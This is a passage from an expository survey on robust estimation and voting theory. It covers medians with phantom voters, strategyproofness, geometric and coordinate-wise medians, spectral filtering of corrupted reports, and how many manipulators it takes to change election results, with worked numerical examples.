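For evenly spaced phantoms, G(x) = x, so both expressions equal x(1 − x), which is at most 1/4. For the median, G(x) = 1/2 below the top of the scale, so the first expression approaches 1/2 as x approaches 1. Other arrangements also achieve 1/16 if they are not too uneven. Half of the phantoms must be below 0.5, at most a third can be at or below 0.25, and at least two thirds must be at or below 0.75, with similar limits at other points.

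Louis and colleagues found that when everyone exaggerates, the plain mean also gives the same result as a median with evenly spaced phantoms. A statistician can therefore get the same estimate by asking for true values and taking their median with the phantoms, or by taking the plain mean of reports that people have pushed to 0 or 1. The median with phantoms has the advantage that nobody has to guess what the others will report.

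Ensuring honest reports can greatly increase the worst-case error. If people reported honestly whatever the rule, the statistician could use an estimator that Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann published in 1950, which averages the n reports together with √n extra reports of 0.5. With a hundred reports, its mean squared error is at most about 0.002, compared with a worst case of about 0.06 for the best generalised median in large samples. Its worst-case error also shrinks towards zero as the number of reports grows, whereas the generalised median's does not. The choice between rules is closer for less extreme distributions. For bell curves cut off at 0 and 1, Caragiannis and colleagues find that the median tends to be more accurate when the values are tightly clustered, and evenly spaced phantoms when they are widely spread.

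### Deriving the median from robustness alone

Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, arrive at the median without assuming that anyone might lie. They consider an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences over a finite list of options in a fixed order. A rule may choose one option or several, and must satisfy three axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The rule never chooses an option if there is another that every voter prefers.
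- **Peak-robustness.** No rejected option could beat a chosen one in a majority vote, under any single-peaked preferences with the same peaks.
- **Tail invariance.** Changing the lowest and highest peaks does not change the outcome if the peaks in between remain the same.

Their theorem is that only the median satisfies all three.

Suppose five voters have peaks at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90, and the options are the whole numbers from 0 to 100. A rule that chose only 40 would fail peak-robustness, because the voters at 10, 20 and 30 all prefer 30. A rule that chose everything from 30 to 40 would also fail, because the same three voters might prefer 0 to 40, and peak-robustness would then require the rule to choose 0 too. But choosing 0 would violate efficiency, because everyone prefers 10 to 0.

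If the lowest peak is 0 and the highest is 100, a rule could still satisfy the first two axioms by choosing every option. Tail invariance excludes this because the outcome would have to stay the same after those two peaks moved inwards, and efficiency would then forbid choosing 0 or 100.

Nakada and Yoshimura present peak-robustness as the counterpart of not relying on a detailed statistical model, and tail invariance as the counterpart of resisting outliers. For a rule that always chooses a single option, peak-robustness alone implies the median, because the median beats any other option in a majority vote. This generalizes Galton's argument for the median. Tail invariance alone is a weak requirement. The trimmed mean that drops one report from each end satisfies it, apart from any rounding to a permitted option. With peaks at 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90, it gives 40, although a majority prefers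 30.

They also weaken peak-robustness, so that a rule fails only if a rejected option would beat a chosen one under all single-peaked preferences with the same peaks. Adding anonymity and two conditions on how the lowest and highest chosen options respond to the peaks gives the quantile rules. These choose every option from one order statistic of the peaks, at or below the median, to another at or above it. With five voters, one such rule chooses everything from the second-lowest peak to the second-highest.

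The robustness axioms neither imply strategyproofness nor follow from it. Always choosing the highest peak is strategyproof, but it violates tail invariance. With an even number of voters, a rule that sometimes chooses the lower of the two middle peaks and sometimes the higher satisfies all three axioms, but a voter may gain by influencing the choice.

### Counting only the side of the outcome

The median is both resistant and strategyproof partly because a report affects it only through which side of the outcome the report lies on. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, call a rule uncompromising if moving a report without crossing the outcome never changes the outcome. They prove that every uncompromising rule is strategyproof for voters who judge outcomes by distance from their own peak. The converse holds for rules that respect unanimity,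 meaning they choose the common peak when all voters share one.

Without unanimity, the converse can fail. Border and Jordan's example is a rule that chooses +1 if anyone reports a positive number and −1 otherwise. Nobody who judges outcomes only by their distance from a preferred point can gain by lying. But when the outcome is −1, a voter can change it to +1 by moving their report away from it, from 0 to 0.1.

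An uncompromising rule is not necessarily resistant, because resistance depends on where the phantoms are. A generalised median is the nth lowest of 2n − 1 values, so it becomes arbitrarily high once n of those values are arbitrarily high. If h phantoms are at plus infinity, making the estimate arbitrarily high takes n − h false reports. A rule that chooses the highest report has h = n − 1, so one false report is enough. For the median of an odd number of reports, it takes (n + 1)/2. If every phantom is at 50, all n reports would have to be false, but the estimate is 50 whenever the honest reports fall on both sides of 50.

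A translation-equivariant rule, whose answer shifts along with the reports, cannot have phantoms at fixed finite values. The only strategyproof, anonymous and range-respecting rules that are also translation-equivariant are therefore the order statistics. Of these, the median has the highest breakdown point (for even n, the two middle reports tie).

Starting from resistance gives a less definite answer. The median has the smallest maximum bias, but many other estimators share its breakdown point of one half. A resistant estimator only has to limit each report's pull, whereas an uncompromising rule must ignore how far each report is from the estimate. For the reports 46, 49, 50, 55 and 350, Huber's estimator with a cut-off of 10 gives 52.5. If the person who reported 55 wants that result, she can get it by reporting 65. Near the estimate, a report's pull grows with its distance, which makes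 Huber's estimator more precise than the median on clean data but also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Smoothing an uncompromising rule does not solve this, because Border and Jordan prove that any such rule that is differentiable everywhere either always gives the same answer or always follows one person.

A false report can move the median only by crossing it. An adversary will make such a report, but the median's resistance limits the damage. A voter with single-peaked preferences has no reason to, because crossing the median can only push the outcome away from her peak. This protection against lying depends on her preferences, but the limit on the damage holds whatever they are. Suppose four members of a committee want to spend 10, 20, 30 and 40 on a project, and a fifth wants to spend either 90 or nothing. If she reports 90, the median is 30. If she reports 0, it falls to 20, which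 she prefers, but no report of hers could bring it any lower.

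## Whether resistance to corruption makes honesty the best strategy

When reports are points on a line, the median limits the damage from false reports and removes the incentive to make them. Many rules do only one of these. A dictatorship and the rule that takes the highest report are both strategyproof, but a single false report (the dictator's, in the first case) can move the result arbitrarily far, so both have the lowest possible breakdown point, 1/n.

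Other rules, such as Huber's estimator and the geometric median, withstand any minority of false reports but reward lying. When each report is a point, such as a site on a map, the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. Each report pulls on it with the same force, however far away, and it lies where the pulls cancel out. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that no minority can drag it arbitrarily far, but a single voter can still gain by lying.

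In their example with three voters, the outcome is the point where three equal pulls cancel, which happens only if they are at 120 degrees to one another. One voter wants (0, 0), another wants a point so far to the right that its pull is always directly rightwards, and the third wants (0, 20). If all three are honest, the outcome is (5.8, 10), which is 11.5 from the third voter's preferred point. If she reports (0, 30) instead, the outcome moves to (8.7, 15), which is only 10 from her preferred point.

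### How resistance limits the gain from lying

Resistance to corruption at least limits how much people can gain by lying. Zampetakis and Zhang (2023), in *Bayesian Strategy-Proof Facility Location via Robust Estimation*, consider a rule for n reports, of which n − k are random draws from a distribution with mean μ and the other k may be anything. If the rule's answer is always within a distance g of μ, a coalition of k people who lie cannot bring the outcome more than 2g closer to what any member wants.

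1. Let the coalition report honestly, and call the outcome T. Its members may have unusual preferences, so count all k of their reports as corrupted. The other reports are random draws, so T is within g of μ.
2. Let the coalition lie, and call the new outcome T′. The other reports have not changed, so T′ is also within g of μ.
3. T and T′ are therefore at most 2g apart, because going from one to the other by way of μ covers at most 2g.
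4. Take a member who wants x. The distance from x to T is at most the distance from x to T′ plus the distance from T′ to T. Lying therefore saves this member at most 2g.

Steps 3 and 4 use only the triangle inequality, so the proof works for any number of coordinates and any lie. If the rule stays within g of μ only with high probability, the limit on gains holds with the same probability.

In a large sample of the running example, corrupting a tenth of the data can shift Huber's estimator by up to 1.7, so a coalition of that size can gain at most 3.4 by misreporting. Suppose its members all want 53. The estimate is 50.4 if they are honest, but it rises to 51.7 if they all report 70, halving its distance from 53.

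Zampetakis and Zhang apply the theorem to estimators for reports with many coordinates, where the limit is of the same order as the estimator's bias. For a coalition of 1% of the people, the limit is about 0.02 standard deviations if honest reports are normally distributed and 0.1 if they are only assumed to have finite variance, ignoring constant factors.

For a coalition of fixed size, the limit can shrink to zero as the group grows. Zampetakis and Zhang show this for the Lugosi-Mendelson median, which splits the reports into batches, averages each batch, and picks a point close to the median of those averages along every direction. The constants in the proof are so large that, even when each report is a single number, the guaranteed limit for one liar falls below one standard deviation only with about 190 billion reports. Zampetakis and Zhang did not try to improve the constants, so the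 method may do much better in practice.

### Why a small gain can still cause trouble

Someone who loses nothing by lying will lie for even the smallest gain. The theorem also assumes that everyone outside the coalition is honest, but if each person has a small reason to lie, everyone may lie.

Suppose 10,000 people choose a number from 0 to 100 by averaging their reports. No one person can move the average by more than 0.01, so nobody can gain much by lying alone. Suppose also that 7,000 people want 40 and 3,000 want 90. The honest average is 55, which is too high for the larger group and too low for the smaller one. People who want 90 therefore report 100, and people who want 40 report less than 40. Once the larger group reports about 14.3, the average is 40 and nobody has a reason to change their report. The combined lies have lowered the average by 15, even though each person could move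 it by at most 0.01.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that a small gain from lying may not be worth pursuing, because someone who lies has to gather information, work out the best lie and risk being caught. The argument is more convincing for the geometric median, where the best lie depends on the positions of the other reports, than for an average, where people only need to know which way to exaggerate.

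### The coordinate-wise median

The simplest way to extend the median to points is to take the median of each coordinate separately. With an odd number of people who judge outcomes by straight-line distance from their preferred point, no individual can gain by lying. A lie cannot bring any coordinate of the outcome closer to the value she prefers, so it cannot reduce the overall distance.

In two dimensions, unlike on a line, a coalition can gain by misreporting. Suppose three people want (0, 5), (5, 0) and (−5, −5). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), which is 5 away from what each of the first two wants. If both of them report (2.5, 2.5), that becomes the outcome, and each is only about 3.5 away. For each of them, the outcome moves 2.5 further away in one coordinate and 2.5 closer in the other.

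Hans Peters, Hans van der Stel and Ton Storcken proved in 1992 that, in the plane with an odd number of people, a rule is strategyproof, anonymous and Pareto-optimal if and only if it is a coordinate-wise median for some pair of perpendicular axes. A Pareto-optimal rule never picks a point if another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. With an even number of people, no rule has all three properties. *Strategy-proofness, Pareto optimality and strictly convex norms* (2001) examines the additional rules that become possible without anonymity. These are still built from medians, but either they give some coalitions more power than others or only three people's reports count.

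Zampetakis and Zhang used the 1992 theorem to prove that a version of the Lugosi-Mendelson median is manipulable, without finding a successful lie. When the reports are the three corners of a triangle, their rule picks the centre of the triangle's inscribed circle. If the triangle is equilateral, that point is not a coordinate-wise median for any choice of axes. The rule is anonymous and Pareto-optimal, so by the theorem it cannot be strategyproof.

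In three or more dimensions, the coordinate-wise median can pick a point even though everyone prefers another. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example in which three people each want to spend a whole budget on a different project, and so report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of each coordinate is 0, so no project gets any money. The geometric median gives each project a third of the budget, which all three people prefer. Nobody has found a characterisation of the anonymous, strategyproof rules in these dimensions like the one for the plane, so other such rules may exist.

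Researchers often judge how well a rule serves the group by the ratio of the total distance between people and the outcome to the smallest total possible. Many, including Zampetakis and Zhang, have described the worst-case ratio for the coordinate-wise median in d dimensions as √d. Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ*, showed that √d is only an upper bound and that the true ratio is below 1.55 in any number of dimensions. In the plane it is √2, or about 1.41, and Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, proved that no other deterministic, anonymous, strategyproof rule has a lower worst-case ratio there.

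Choosing the direction of the axes at random reduces the worst-case average in the plane to 4/π, or about 1.27. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (Song, 2026) extends the calculation to measures that give more weight to the people who end up furthest away. Individuals still cannot gain by lying, because the rule is strategyproof for every direction that might be drawn.

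### The geometric median in large groups

The geometric median minimizes total distance by definition, but it gives voters a reason to lie. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure this incentive by dividing a voter's distance from the outcome when she is honest by her distance after her best possible lie. In the three-voter example, the ratio is 1.15. They prove that the ratio has no upper bound across profiles.

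The ratio can be very large when the other reports lie almost along a line. A voter can then move the outcome easily along that line but hardly at all across it. Since every voter pulls with the same force, she does best to direct more of her pull along the line by reporting a point closer to it than the one she wants.

Their main theorem concerns large groups whose reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution in five or more dimensions. Let Λ be the resistance to moving the outcome in the stiffest direction divided by the resistance in the easiest one. With high probability, the ratio of honest to dishonest distance is then at most slightly above

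(1 + Λ)/(2√Λ)

El-Mhamdi and colleagues derive this expression for two dimensions and give looser bounds for higher dimensions, but the Kantorovich inequality, a standard result about matrices, makes it exact in every dimension. If the outcome is equally easy to move in all directions, Λ is 1 and lying brings almost no advantage. The limit is 1.25 for Λ = 4 and about 5 for Λ = 100. One voter among many can move the outcome only slightly, so only someone who is already very close to getting what she wants can reach a high ratio.

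The geometric median is common in machine learning when many users train one model together. Each user's computer sends a list of proposed corrections to the model's parameters, and a central server combines the lists. A single user can move the average of the lists to any value, so designers often replace it with the geometric median. Most research on this defence assumes that the majority of users are honest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue, however, that when a model moderates or recommends content, every user may want to influence it.

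They also warn of a vicious cycle. If opinions are already polarised along one dimension, strategic voters move their reports closer to it. The reports then lie more nearly along a line, which increases the reward for doing so again. Eventually, the other dimensions might have no effect on the result. Rescaling the coordinates before taking the geometric median can weaken the pull along polarised dimensions, but how to compute the right scale is an open problem.

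### Corruption spread over many coordinates

The coordinate-wise median's cost to the group stays below 1.55 times the minimum, but its error as an estimate can grow with √d. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain that when a fraction ε of the reports is corrupted, both this median and the geometric median can be wrong by about ε√d standard deviations. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) states the result for the geometric median of normal data. The unavoidable error is only of order ε, regardless of the number of coordinates.

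Suppose each report in the running example contains 10,000 measurements, each with a true value of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. An honest report's overall distance from the truth is then about 10 × √10,000 = 1,000. The adversary controls a tenth of the million reports and submits 60 for every measurement, perhaps with slight variations so that the reports do not match. Each number is unremarkable, and the false reports are no further from the truth than the honest ones.

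| Estimate | Error in each measurement | Overall distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 100 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.4 | 140 |
| Geometric median | 1.1 | 112 |
| Mean after spectral filtering | about 0.01 | about 1 |

Whether an error of 140 matters depends on what the reports are for. If they are votes on a compromise, the error raises the honest voters' average distance from the outcome by 1 per cent, from about 1,000 to 1,010. If they are measurements of one true vector, the error is about 140 times that of the filtered mean.

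### Spectral filtering

Spectral filtering looks for groups of reports that err in the same direction. It does not need to find every false report, because those that err in different directions largely cancel out. To move the mean by δ in some direction, a fraction ε of the reports must be δ/ε from the truth in that direction on average. This adds about δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. In the example, δ is 100 and ε is 0.1, so the false reports add about 100,000 to a variance that would otherwise be 100.

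Diakonikolas and Kane describe the method in these steps:

1. Discard any report that is much further from the coordinate-wise median than an honest one could plausibly be.
2. Average the remaining reports and find the direction in which they vary most. This direction is the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to what honest reports would produce, stop and return the average.
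4. Otherwise, measure each report's distance from the average along that direction and remove some of the most distant reports. One version removes everything beyond a point where there are far more reports than honest data would explain. Another removes reports at random, with a higher probability for more distant ones.
5. Return to step 2.

Step 4 usually also removes some honest reports. In the first version, at least two thirds of the removed reports are false, so the data get cleaner with each round. In the example, the false reports are 900 from the average along the chosen direction and the honest ones are about 100 from it, so a single round can remove all the false reports and almost no honest ones.

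An adversary that knows the method will make its reports less conspicuous. To move the mean by 5, it must place them about 50 from the true mean, all in the same direction, which raises the variance from 100 to about 315 and triggers the filter. To move the mean by 1.4, it can place them only 14 away, which raises the variance to about 108 and may not trigger the filter. In general, the error that remains for normal data is of order ε√log(1/ε) standard deviations, regardless of the number of coordinates.

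This guarantee requires roughly d/ε² reports, or a million in the example. It also requires knowing how much honest reports vary. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025), which applies filtering to machine learning, describes a version that estimates that variation from separate clean samples. The version's threshold for stopping is about 4.5 to 9 times the largest variance in those samples.

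Filtering does not make honesty the best strategy. Reports that pass the filter count fully towards the average, so people can gain by exaggerating as much as they can without being filtered out. Zampetakis and Zhang proved that a coalition can gain at most twice the filter's error, which does not grow with the number of coordinates, d. With the coordinate-wise median, no individual can gain by lying, but the error from corruption grows with √d.

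### How far an accurate estimate must move

The limit of 2g can greatly overstate what a coalition can gain, because g includes sampling error. The gain depends on how far the coalition can move the outcome from where honest reports would put it, not from the truth. With 10,000 honest reports of a single number, for example, the median has a standard error of 0.125, but changing one report typically moves it by no more than about 0.0025.

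Empirical sensitivity, as Iverson and colleagues call it, is the largest change an adversary can make to an estimate by altering a fraction ε of a random honest sample, averaged over such samples. If the coalition's preferences are random draws like everyone else's, the triangle inequality limits its average gain to the empirical sensitivity.

They proved in 2026 that for normal data with d coordinates, any estimator about as accurate as the mean has, for at least some true values, an empirical sensitivity of at least the order of

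ε + √(εd/n)

standard deviations. The term ε arises, as before, because corruption can look like a small change in the true value.

The term √(εd/n) comes from ordinary sampling variation. An accurate estimate must vary from sample to sample by about √(d/n) standard deviations. If we divide the sample into 1/ε equal blocks and replace one block at a time with fresh honest reports, the Efron-Stein inequality bounds the estimate's variance by half the sum of the average squared changes. Replacing at least one of the blocks must therefore cause an average squared change of at least 2ε times the variance, which means a change of order √(εd/n). An adversary can cause this much change by replacing that block with fresh honest reports, none of which would look unusual.

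This second term is larger when ε is below d/n. With a million reports of 10,000 measurements each, that means a corrupted fraction below 1 per cent. Iverson and colleagues describe an estimator that matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors, but it takes too long to compute for large problems. Whether a fast estimator can do equally well is an open question.

The bound also applies to the median of a single coordinate, which is strategyproof, so it does not imply that every accurate estimator rewards lying.

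### Adversaries and strategic reporters

The comparison between corrupted data and strategic voting has limits. Zampetakis and Zhang assume that honest reports are independent draws from one distribution, which they acknowledge may be restrictive for preferences. If the distribution is symmetric, the value a statistician wants to estimate also minimises the total distance in a large group, so an accurate estimate is a good compromise. Otherwise the two goals can conflict. If a tenth of the voters sincerely wanted 60 in every coordinate, their votes would look the same as the adversary's reports in the example, and spectral filtering would delete them. The committee would then be ignoring a minority's preferences, which is more serious than the small loss of precision when a statistician discards honest but unusual measurements.

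Guarantees against corruption also fail once too many people lie, whereas strategyproofness removes the reason to lie for everyone at once.

But with several coordinates, strategyproofness requires more of people's preferences than a single best point. Suppose a committee uses the coordinate-wise median to fund a bridge and the road leading to it. Two members report (0, 0) and (2, 10), in millions. The third wants 5 for each, but thinks spending more on one than the other is a waste. If she reports (5, 5), the outcome is 2 for the bridge and 5 for the road. If she reports (5, 2), each gets 2, which she prefers. The rule is strategyproof for people who judge outcomes by straight-line distance from their best point, but she also cares whether the two amounts match.

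Finally, strategic reports change when the rule changes. A statistician can try a new estimator on old data, and the bound on its error still holds if the corrupted fraction is small enough. Trying a new voting rule on old votes is less informative. When the 10,000 people in the earlier example know that the group will average their reports, 7,000 report about 14.3 and 3,000 report 100. The median of those reports is 14.3, which nobody wants. If the group had announced beforehand that it would use the median, people could have reported honestly, and the outcome would have been 40.

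## How many dishonest voters it takes to change a result

False reports can move a median a little or a lot. In a two-candidate election, they either change the winner or have no effect, so the important measure is how often they change the winner.

Suppose 10,000 people choose between candidates A and B, each by tossing a fair coin. The candidate with more votes wins, and another toss settles a tie. Each vote adds 1 to A's lead or subtracts 1 from it, so the lead averages 0 and has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100.

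Now suppose faulty machines misrecord each vote with probability 0.01. Each error moves the lead by 2, but about half the errors favour A and half favour B. A hundred errors therefore move the lead by only 16 votes on average (the standard deviation is 2 × √100 = 20). Near zero, the lead has a probability density of about 0.004 per vote, so the chance that the errors carry it across zero is about 16 × 0.004, or 6.4 per cent. O'Donnell (2014), in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, gives the general formula for a large electorate in which each vote has a probability δ of error:

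(1/π) arccos(1 − 2δ)

The chance does not depend on the number of voters.

An adversary who picks which 100 votes to change switches them all from the leader to the other candidate, which cuts the lead by 200, or two standard deviations. This changes the result about 95 per cent of the time, and fails only if the leader had at least 5,100 votes.

A coalition of 100 voters that forms before the election has less power, because it can change only its own members' votes. If it sees the other 9,900 votes before voting, it can decide the result whenever A and B are less than 100 votes apart in that count, which happens 68 per cent of the time.

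| Number of votes | Machines misrecord them at random | A coalition formed in advance casts them | An adversary picks which to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 8% | 16% |
| 50 | 4.5% | 38% | 68% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 68% | 95% |
| 200 | 9.0% | 96% | over 99.9% |

With a million voters, random errors in 1 per cent of votes still change the result 6.4 per cent of the time. An adversary who changes the same number of votes practically always succeeds, because this moves the lead by 20,000 votes and the lead's standard deviation is only 1,000.

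### The √n threshold

In an evenly balanced election with n voters, a coalition much smaller than √n can rarely change the result, while a much larger one usually can. A coalition of √n voters is a fraction 1/√n of the electorate, which is also roughly the fraction of corrupted data above which corruption causes more error in the median than sampling does.

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2020), in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, proved a version of this for scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. Under one such rule, the Borda count, if 10,000 voters rank three candidates at random, the difference between two candidates' scores has a standard deviation of 141 points. Ten manipulators can change that difference by at most 20 points, and the top two candidates are within 20 points of each other about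 17 per cent of the time. With a million voters, the standard deviation is 1,414 points and ten manipulators can change the result only 1.7 per cent of the time.

For coalitions smaller than order √n, the theorem requires a fixed number of candidates and independent votes, though voters may have different probabilities of casting each possible vote. The difference between any two candidates' scores must also vary enough from voter to voter.

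For larger coalitions that are still a vanishing share of the electorate, Procaccia and Rosenschein also assume that all votes come from the same distribution. The coalition can then almost never change the result if a single candidate has the highest expected score, but if two or more candidates tie for it, the coalition can almost always choose which of them wins.

The threshold therefore applies to elections that are balanced on average. If each voter chooses A with probability 0.51, A's expected lead is 2 per cent of the electorate, and an adversary must change about 1 per cent of the votes to cancel it. With 10,000 voters, that is 100 votes, which happens to equal √n, but with a million voters it is 10,000 votes, ten times √n.

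*Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, by Xia and Conitzer, extended the result to a much larger class of rules, in which each ballot produces a list of scores and the outcome depends only on the order of the totals. This class includes instant runoff and almost every other common rule. If the coalition grows in proportion to nᵖ, with p below ½, its chance of being able to change the result shrinks at least as fast as n^(p − ½). With p = ¼, for instance, a coalition of ten among 10,000 voters grows to a hundred among 100 million, and the bound on its chance becomes ten times smaller.

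Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2018), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, studied coalitions of exactly c√n voters. They make four assumptions:

- The number of candidates is fixed.
- The rule treats all voters alike.
- Votes are independent draws from one distribution, which gives every ranking at least some minimum probability.
- Every candidate's chance of winning stays above some minimum as the electorate grows. This excludes lopsided elections.

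They prove that if c is large enough, the coalition can elect any candidate with probability close to 1. Since every candidate has a reasonable chance of winning, changing a few multiples of √n votes in a random set is usually enough to elect the coalition's favourite. The rule treats voters alike, so it does not matter whose votes change, and a somewhat larger coalition contains enough voters of every kind to make the changes.

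The constants in this proof are far from tight. For two candidates and a 95 per cent chance of success, the formula gives a c of about 115, which would require more dishonest voters than there are people in an electorate of 10,000. Under majority rule, c = 2 is enough.

For generalised scoring rules, Mossel and colleagues also prove that the coalition's chance of success rises smoothly with c. The middle column of percentages in the table above shows this for majority rule, with the chance rising from 8 per cent at c = 0.1 to 96 per cent at c = 2. Computationally hard problems often have an abrupt transition, so a smooth rise suggests that manipulators can usually work out whether they can succeed.

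In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Walsh (2010) found the same pattern in simulated instant-runoff elections. A coalition of about √n voters who all submitted the same ballot could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time. These elections had as many candidates as honest voters, so the threshold seems to hold even without the theorems' assumption of a fixed number of candidates.

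### Which two-candidate rule resists best

Changing about √n well-chosen votes out of n can change the result under majority rule, but no fair alternative is more resistant. A two-candidate rule is balanced if each candidate wins for exactly half of the possible lists of votes. Heilman (2021), in *Designing Stable Elections*, proves that if the number of voters is odd and an adversary may change k votes after seeing them all, then among balanced rules, majority rule lets the adversary change the result on the fewest lists. With three voters and one change, the adversary succeeds on six of the eight lists under majority rule, failing only when the vote is unanimous. Under a dictatorship, which is also balanced, the adversary succeeds on all eight.

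The proof, which Heilman credits to Daniel Kane, starts with the set of lists that elect A. The adversary can turn a win for B into a win for A if the list is within k changes of that set. By Harper's inequality, no set of the same size has fewer neighbours one change away than the set of lists in which A has a majority. Applying the inequality k times covers k changes, and the same argument works for lists that elect B.

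With 10,001 voters, an adversary who picks 100 votes can change the result at least 95 per cent of the time under every balanced rule. An unbalanced rule can resist the adversary better, but only because one candidate usually wins regardless. Nobody has proved a similar theorem for three or more candidates.

For random errors, the most stable balanced rule is a dictatorship. If machines misrecord 1 per cent of votes, a dictatorship gives the wrong result 1 per cent of the time, while majority rule does so 6.4 per cent of the time. To exclude such rules, O'Donnell considers only those in which every voter has little influence, where influence is the probability that changing that one vote would change the result. Under majority rule with n voters, this probability is about 0.8/√n, or 0.8 per cent with 10,000 voters. Elchanan Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz proved in 2005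 that, as voters' influence shrinks to zero, any advantage in stability that a balanced rule can have over majority rule also shrinks to zero.

A two-stage system like the US electoral college is less stable than a simple majority. Heilman calculates that with 51 equal states and very rare random errors, the result is 5.7 times as likely to change. In simulations with the states' actual sizes, it is more than four times as likely. The difference is much larger when an adversary can choose which votes to change. In 2016, changing 38,875 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have changed the winner, while reversing the national lead of about 3 million votes would have taken about 1.5 million changes.

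### A rule that resists coalitions formed in advance

Some voting rules defend better than majority rule against a coalition that forms before anyone votes. Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial raised this problem in computer science in 1985, when they asked how a group could agree on a random coin toss if some members cheat. Honest members announce random bits, the cheaters announce theirs last, and a fixed rule combines all the bits. *Resilient functions* (2024) calls a rule resilient to coalitions of size q if no fixed set of q voters is likely to influence the result when everyone else votes at random.

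Majority rule is resilient to coalitions of order √n, as *Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* (2019) notes. In 1993, Miklós Ajtai and Linial proved that some rule is resilient to coalitions of order n/(log n)². Their proof used random choices and did not give a rule that anyone could efficiently compute. Meka (2015), in *Explicit resilient functions matching Ajtai-Linial*, constructed one that works in much the same way. With 102,400 voters, a rule of this type could work as follows:

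1. Divide the voters into 10,240 blocks of ten. The division passes if all ten voters in at least one block choose A.
2. Do the same for about 15,000 different divisions of the same voters.
3. Elect A if every division passes, and B otherwise.

If everyone votes at random, a block votes unanimously for A with probability 1/1,024, so each division has ten such blocks on average. The chance that a division has none is about 1 in 22,000. With about 15,000 divisions, A and B are equally likely to win. This calculation treats the divisions as if they involved different voters, which Meka proves is nearly accurate when the blocks overlap little.

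Suppose a coalition of 100 voters wants B to win. Its members can spoil at most 100 of the 10,240 blocks in each division by voting for B, which reduces A's chance of winning from 50 to about 47 per cent. If the coalition supports A instead, it can rescue a failing division only when one of its members is in a block where everyone else has chosen A, so A's chance rises to only about 53 per cent. Under majority rule, the same coalition would raise its candidate's chance to 62 per cent.

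An adversary who sees all the votes before choosing which to change can defeat this rule much more easily. If A has won, some division almost always passed with only one unanimous block, and changing one vote in that block elects B. If B has won, usually only one or two divisions failed. Each failed division contains about a hundred blocks with nine votes for A, so one more vote for A in any of those blocks makes that division pass. One well-chosen change reverses the result about 85 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent of the time in a majority vote of this size.

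Under majority rule, one voter can rarely change the result, but when the vote is close enough, any one of about half the voters could. Under the block rule, there is usually a voter who could change the result alone, but at most about a hundred of the 102,400 voters are in that position. A coalition formed in advance is unlikely to include any of them, but an adversary who sees the votes can find them. The block rule can therefore resist far larger coalitions than majority rule can, even though majority rule is, by Harper's inequality, the best defence against an adversary who picks which votes to change after seeing them.

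The block rule is also consistent with the theorem of Mossel and colleagues that a coalition a few multiples of √n in size can usually elect anyone. Their theorem applies only to rules that treat all voters alike, whereas the block rule's result depends on which voters share a block. The block rule still follows clear majorities. If every voter chose A with probability 0.51, A would win about 92 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent if the probability were 0.49.

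The advantage over majority rule appears only in large electorates. Without constant factors, n/(log n)² is about 120 for 10,000 voters, where √n is 100. For a billion voters, the figures are about 2.3 million and 32,000. Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that no balanced rule based on yes-or-no votes can resist coalitions larger than order n/log n. The true limit lies between n/(log n)² and n/log n.

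Allowing more detailed votes does not remove the problem. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026), in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*, prove that when there are two possible results and each voter may choose from a longer list of messages, some coalition of order n/√log n can almost always force one of the results, though it may not be able to choose which. Suppose that each of n voters picks a whole number from 0 to n − 1, and B wins if anyone picks 0. A single voter can elect B, but no small coalition can make A's victory much more likely than 37 per cent, because everyone outside the coalition must also avoid 0.

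### Rankings as estimates of a true order

In the examples so far, votes have been coin tosses, so neither candidate was the right choice. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet instead assumed that the candidates have a correct order and that each voter ranks any two of them correctly with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. An election is then an estimate of that order, and a natural rule is to choose the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the order that makes the ballots received most probable.

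For two candidates, this is majority rule. With 10,000 honest voters, each correct with probability p = 0.51, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If an adversary changes 100 correct votes to incorrect ones, that figure falls to about 50 per cent.

With three candidates, majorities can contradict one another. Suppose nine voters submit these rankings:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
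|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B |

A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Under Condorcet's model, each time a voter disagrees with a proposed order on a pair of candidates, the probability of the ballots is multiplied by (1 − p)/p. The most likely order is therefore the one with the fewest disagreements. Here it is A, B, C, with ten disagreements, followed by B, C, A, with twelve.

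Condorcet solved the problem for two and three candidates. About two centuries later, Peyton Young showed that the answer for any number of candidates is the rule John Kemeny proposed in 1959, which chooses the order with the fewest disagreements. The Mallows model gives the same estimate, with φ = (1 − p)/p.

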